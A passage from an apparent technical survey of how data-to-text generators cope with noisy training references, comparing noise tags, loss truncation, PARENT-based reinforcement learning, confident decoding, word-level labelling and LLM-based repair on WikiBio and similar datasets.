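In the example, the conditional model has "writer" in its input and predicts it straight after "is a". Suppose it gives "writer" a probability of 0.6 and "french" 0.01. The unconditional model, which lacks that input, doesn't favour any profession and gives "french" 0.02. The conditional model's top prediction is wrong, and its loss on "french" is 4.6, compared with 3.9 for the unconditional model, so "french" counts as noise. At the next position, the conditional model correctly predicts "writer". If no other word meets both conditions, the score is 1/6, or 0.17.

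The unconditional model is a partial-input baseline, since it learns the targets with the source removed. Kaushik and Lipton used such baselines to get one accuracy for a whole benchmark. Filippova scores each pair by comparing the two models token by token. A word that the unconditional model predicts better probably didn't come from the source table.

However, the conditional model learned from the same noisy pairs. In the invented dataset where half of the biographies say "American" without support, it would predict "American" every time and be right for that half. Those references fail the first condition, so the score would miss the most common unsupported claim and catch only rarer ones such as "french". Filippova tests both scores by their effect on a generator and doesn't compare them with human judgments of the references.

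### Telling the generator how noisy each pair is

Filippova sorts the pairs by score into five groups of equal size and puts a tag for the group at the start of each source. She then trains an ordinary generator on all the pairs. When the generator writes about a new table, it always receives the tag for the cleanest group.

This works because the tag is part of the input, so the generator can learn separate frequencies for each group. Suppose 70 percent of all references contain an unsupported nationality, but only 10 percent of those in the cleanest group do. Given the cleanest tag, the best model would add an unsupported nationality 10 percent of the time. It can still learn grammar and vocabulary from the noisy pairs. The dialogue model CTRL works in a similar way.

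Raters judged the outputs for 200 test tables, with three ratings for each output. They could accept non-expert background knowledge, and often used "mostly faithful" for inferences such as a nationality from a birthplace. Filippova also included the outputs of a rival method, confident decoding, which Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, built into the decoder. Coverage is the average number of table cells whose information appears in the output, and the other figures are percentages, except BLEU:

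| Model | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Coverage | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 90 | 51 | 67 | 4.5 | 41.0 |
| Word-overlap tags | 93 | 76 | 82 | 4.3 | 36.5 |
| Language-model tags | 96 | 66 | 80 | 4.5 | 36.1 |
| Confident decoding | 95 | 68 | 92 | 4.1 | 38.1 |

The language-model tags raised the share of faithful outputs by 15 points and left coverage unchanged. The word-overlap tags raised the share by 25 points but slightly reduced coverage. In the human evaluation, the language-model score did better on fluency and coverage, as Filippova writes, but its outputs were faithful less often than those from the word-overlap score, by about two standard errors if the outputs are treated as independent.

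She thinks the language-model score has the advantage of allowing paraphrases and simple inferences. For example, one reference calls Ozren Nedoklan a Yugoslav footballer and manager. His table has no occupation field and doesn't contain "Yugoslav", so the word-overlap score is high. But the language-model score is zero, because the names of his clubs and a field for his years as manager make the occupation predictable.

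The tags might also work partly by making sentences shorter. Outputs averaged 18.7 tokens with the language-model tags, 17.8 with the word-overlap tags and 17.2 with confident decoding. The three methods rank in the same order on coverage. Filippova suspects that the cleanest word-overlap tag may simply mark short references. She gives no average length for the default model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from shorter outputs.

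BLEU fell by about five points although people preferred the results, as one would expect with references this noisy.

### Dropping noisy examples

A simpler use of the scores is to discard the noisy pairs. Filippova trained the same network on only the cleanest 20 percent of pairs, as measured by word overlap. PARENT recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7 percent and BLEU from 41.0 to 31.9, while PARENT precision barely rose, from 75.9 to 76.3 percent. Training on all the pairs with word-overlap tags gave a precision of 79.5 percent and a recall of 40.9 percent. The noisy pairs were therefore useful for training when they were tagged. She tried only one cutoff, and a milder one might have reduced recall less.

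Kang and Hashimoto let the generator itself decide which examples to drop. Their loss truncation builds on the finding that headlines with unsupported facts have a higher log loss, and has three steps:

1. Train on all examples in the ordinary way. Early losses say little about which examples are invalid, and even an invalid headline can teach the model to write fluently.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the threshold that a chosen share c of them exceeds.
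3. Continue training, but ignore every example whose loss is above the threshold. Update the threshold every 10,000 examples.

For the Gigaword headlines, Kang and Hashimoto set c, the fraction of examples dropped, to 0.6. Only 35 percent of the headlines in their sample needed facts from outside the article, so the method must have dropped at least 25 of every 100 headlines even though the article supported them. They acknowledge that the method favours headlines that are easy to predict.

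They also prove a bound on how distinguishable the model is from the data. If KL꜀ is the divergence between the data that remain and the model, then

TV² ≤ KL꜀/2 + 2c + c².

For the model that never writes "American" although 5 percent of the references do, this bound limits TV to 0.32, while Pinsker's inequality gives no limit. But TV cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when c is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. At c = 0.6, the setting used on Gigaword, it guarantees nothing because the last two terms alone add up to 1.56.

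The experiments are better evidence. When Kang and Hashimoto sampled headlines from the model, truncation raised their quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered their diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. A combined score, which would be 1 if nobody could tell the headlines from human-written ones, rose only from 0.55 to 0.58.

Kang and Hashimoto measured factual accuracy only after adding a second technique, which was to generate many headlines, keep the 10% with the lowest loss and pick one of those at random. Crowd workers rated these headlines 3.79 on average, compared with 3.51 for beam search and 3.63 for human headlines. Diversity fell to 0.12. They didn't apply the same selection to a model trained with ordinary log loss, so the selection may have contributed as much to the gain in accuracy as the truncation did.

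Tian and colleagues consider it impractical to drop whole examples from WikiBio because so many of its references are divergent. Most of those references also contain correct facts, which a generator could still learn from.

### Replacing most of the log loss with a reward

Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020), in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation*, keep every pair but reduce the generator's incentive to copy the references. They first train a generator with log loss. In a second phase, it writes two sentences for each table, one by sampling and one by greedy decoding, and the sampled sentence earns the reward

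r = PARENT(sampled sentence) − PARENT(greedy sentence).

The loss is −r times the log probability of the sampled sentence. Training therefore makes the sampled sentence more likely if it scores higher than the greedy one and less likely if it scores lower. Subtracting the greedy score keeps the reward from being large just because a table has an easy reference. The generator also trains on its own words in this phase, which reduces exposure bias.

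A generator can raise a metric without writing better sentences, so Rebuffel and colleagues add 0.1 times the ordinary log loss to 0.9 times the reward loss. They first tried a weight of 0.9987 for the reward. PARENT scores rose a good deal, but fluency dropped drastically and BLEU was less than half that of earlier models.

On WikiBio, the lower weight raised a recurrent network's PARENT precision from 78.7 to 80.0 percent, its recall from 45.2 to 46.6 and its BLEU from 42.8 to 44.2. Its sentences became slightly longer, so the gain in precision didn't come from shorter output. On WebNLG, whose references people wrote from the data, BLEU rose from 54.9 to 63.2.

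The network was trained to maximise PARENT, the same metric on which it improved. Raters found 72.6 percent of its WikiBio outputs factual and 94 percent at least mostly fluent, but they didn't rate its outputs from before the second phase. The human evaluation therefore doesn't show how much the reward helped.

The reward also has PARENT's weaknesses, such as giving full credit for a lucky guess. Rebuffel and colleagues add that PARENT is unreliable when a table describes several people. In a basketball report, the sentence "James Harden scored 20 points" could get a high PARENT score if any player in the game had scored 20.

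### Decoders that separate supported words from the rest

Tian and colleagues conjecture that a generator hallucinates when it writes an informative word without attending to the source. For each word, they compute a confidence score

C = A + (1 − A) · P_B.

A lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the decoder's choice depends on the source. P_B is the word's probability under a second language model, which learns the fixed phrases of the genre. With hypothetical but typical values, a word such as "born" might have A = 0.3 and P_B = 0.9, which gives a confidence of 0.93. A profession copied from the table, with A = 0.8 and P_B = 0.01, gets 0.80. An invented profession, with A = 0.3 and P_B = 0.01, gets only 0.31.

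The second language model must not learn facts about individuals. If the only Walter in the training data is a pilot, the model could learn "Walter is a pilot" as a fixed phrase. Tian and colleagues therefore hide from it much of the information about earlier words that came from the source.

During training, the program samples a subset of each reference's words, favouring those with high confidence. The generator learns from this subset, so it can use the supported part of a noisy reference. During generation, the program can also replace words below a confidence threshold with an empty token, which it deletes at the end.

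An ordinary generator had called Frank Lino "an American criminal defense attorney". The new system left out the invented profession but ended the sentence abruptly with "is an American." "American" is not in the table either, though it is a reasonable inference from his birth in Brooklyn. A word this common in biographies could also get a high P_B and pass as part of a fixed phrase even when nothing supports it.

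In Tian and colleagues' own evaluation of 500 outputs, confident decoding raised the share of faithful outputs from 79.6 to 86.8 percent for one generator, while average length fell from 19.1 to 17.0 words. For another generator, raising the threshold for the empty token from 0.5 to 0.8 increased faithful outputs from 79.4 to 84.8 percent but cut fully fluent ones from 97.0 to 89.6 percent.

The 86.8 percent is higher than the 68 percent in Filippova's evaluation, although the automatic scores in the two papers match and so probably come from the same system. Tian and colleagues' raters accepted a fact if either the table or the reference supported it, so a guess that happened to match the reference counted as faithful. Filippova's raters had to rely on the table and general knowledge. Percentages from different papers on this subject are therefore not comparable, even for the same dataset.

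*Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti et al., 2021) labels each word of a reference before training. A noun, adjective or number gets a score of 1 if it is in the table. Otherwise its score depends on how often it co-occurs with one of the table's entries across the dataset. The method averages these scores over each statement, such as a date of birth, and marks the statement as unsupported if the average is 0.4 or lower.

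On 300 sentences, people agreed with 81 percent of the program's marks, but it found only 60 percent of the words they considered unsupported. Its overall accuracy was 87.5 percent, but the figures imply that about 23 percent of the words were unsupported, so a program that marked nothing would have been right on about 77 percent.

The generator built by Rebuffel and colleagues has three parallel decoders, for content, hallucination and fluency, and adds up their internal states with adjustable weights. In the training reference "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", only "Italian" is unsupported by the table. For the other words, the content and fluency decoders each have a weight of 0.5 and the hallucination decoder has a weight of 0. At "Italian", the hallucination decoder gets the content decoder's weight, so the content decoder doesn't learn to produce such words. To write about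 new tables, they use weights of 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency. Removing the hallucination decoder raised PARENT precision from 79.0 to 80.4 percent but lowered recall from 46.4 to 45.0.

A cheaper way to use the labels is to delete the marked words from the references and train an ordinary generator. Raters compared both methods on WikiBio:

| Text | Fluent or mostly fluent | Factual | Coverage |
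|---|---|---|---|
| References | 98.7% | 32.0% | 4.47 |
| Generator trained with marked words deleted | 93.5% | 86.1% | 4.07 |
| Generator with three decoders | 99.6% | 76.6% | 4.46 |

Deletion gave the most factual outputs but the least informative ones. For Wayne R. Dynes, whose table gives a date of birth and three occupations, it produced only "wayne r. dynes is a professor." The raters didn't judge an ordinary generator trained on the unchanged references. As measured by the labelling program, the three decoders reduced unsupported words from 4.2 to 1.4 percent of the output, but that program also supplied the training labels.

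Rebuffel and colleagues also trained generators on ToTTo's original sentences, before the annotators' corrections. These are the percentages of outputs that raters called fully fluent and fully factual:

| Generator | Fluent | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| Word-overlap scores in the input | 38.2 | 32.4 |
| Marked words deleted | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| Three decoders | 50.0 | 55.9 |

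Deletion left so many broken references that the generator learned to write fragments, such as "range from 1.25 to 37." All the percentages are multiples of 1/34, which suggests that the raters saw only 34 outputs per system. If so, the three decoders produced only two more factual outputs than deletion did, but 14 more fluent ones. The word-overlap result only partly tests Filippova's method, because Rebuffel and colleagues apparently used the score itself instead of five equal groups, and they report that few training examples had a score of zero.

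The methods require very different amounts of work. Tags leave the network unchanged, and the language-model version needs only one model besides the default generator. Loss truncation takes a few lines of code and a choice of c. Reinforcement learning works with any generator but has to produce and score two sentences per table, and a badly chosen weight ruins fluency. Confident decoding requires a new attention mechanism, a second language model and a new training objective. The three decoders depend on a grammatical parser and a hand-tuned labelling threshold. For WikiBio, I would try the tags first, because they take little effort and raters found a large improvement when they judged the same network with and without them.

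### Error rates of large language models

All of these methods were designed for small networks that learned the task from one dataset. Large language models write more fluently, but they also make errors when describing data. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kasner and Dušek that prompted open models with 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral. Between 76 and 86 percent of the models' texts contained at least one error.

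*An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) found far lower rates after fine-tuning. Three graduate students judged texts about restaurants, knowledge graphs and Wikipedia tables, and found errors in 12 to 21 percent of Llama 2's texts and 23 to 37 percent of those from the much smaller T5-base. These figures are approximate, since the paper describes a majority vote on 20 texts per model and dataset, which can only give multiples of 5 percent.

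The tasks probably account for much of the difference between the two studies. Kasner and Dušek's inputs included weather forecasts and charts that average more than 3,000 tokens, and a text about so much data has more chances to contain an error. Their models also had no training examples for the task. Both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their results don't indicate how often the best models in 2026 make errors.

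Mahapatra and Garain also sorted test examples by how far the reference diverged from the source. For every model they tested, automatic scores for factual consistency fell as divergence rose. They varied the test examples and not the training data, so this result doesn't establish that noisy training pairs caused the errors. At least one of the metrics also compares names in the output with names in the reference, so an output that is faithful to the source can lose points when the reference contains different names.

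### References written or repaired by language models

Song and colleagues had a large model write reference texts instead of mining them. They started with 100 development inputs in each of five domains, including ice hockey games, weather forecasts and phone specifications, but had no human-written texts for them. The large model wrote texts for these inputs, for parts of them and for slightly altered versions, which gave 2,000 to 65,000 training pairs per domain. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the pairs with ordinary log loss.

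As judged by two language models, the small model made fewer errors in all five domains than the same model when prompted or fine-tuned on WebNLG. In two domains it outperformed a much larger fine-tuned model. Using five times as many real inputs, without the partial and altered versions, brought only modest gains.

Any error by the large model becomes noise in the new references, so its training matters. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on different datasets before having it write references. WebNLG gave the best overall balance of faithfulness and coverage. KELM-Q1, a filtered collection of pairs built automatically from Wikidata and Wikipedia, gave worse results on both measures in most domains. Filtering evidently did not make these pairs as useful as WebNLG's human-written ones, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

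Another option is to repair the existing text. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares ways of correcting answers that a language model has based on retrieved documents. Rewriting unsupported claims lowered the share of answers judged to contain hallucinations by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. Deleting the claims left fewer hallucinations than rewriting them, according to all three judges.

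But deletion can also remove correct information. When one claim combined an unsupported date with a supported detail, deletion removed both, while rewriting kept the detail. The experiment repaired outputs, not training references, but Rebuffel and colleagues faced a similar choice with marked words. Rewriting might avoid the broken sentences that made deletion fail on ToTTo, but leave more noise in the references.

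Smaller models can also learn to make repairs. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes work in which a large language model inserts errors into texts and a small editing model learns to remove them. This method can produce any number of training examples without human annotation. An editor trained this way may still miss the noise in mined references, since the background knowledge a journalist adds is usually true and does not resemble an inserted error.

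To filter or repair references, a language model must also find the unsupported words reliably. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared the errors that two people and Gemma 3 marked in the same texts. When any overlap between marked passages counted as a match, the F1 score was 0.34 between the two people and 0.16 between one of them and Gemma 3. The language models marked more errors when they were asked to be more lenient and given an example of a correct passage. Because even people agree so little, an engineer who filters a dataset this way should have several people check a sample of what the filter removes and what it keeps.
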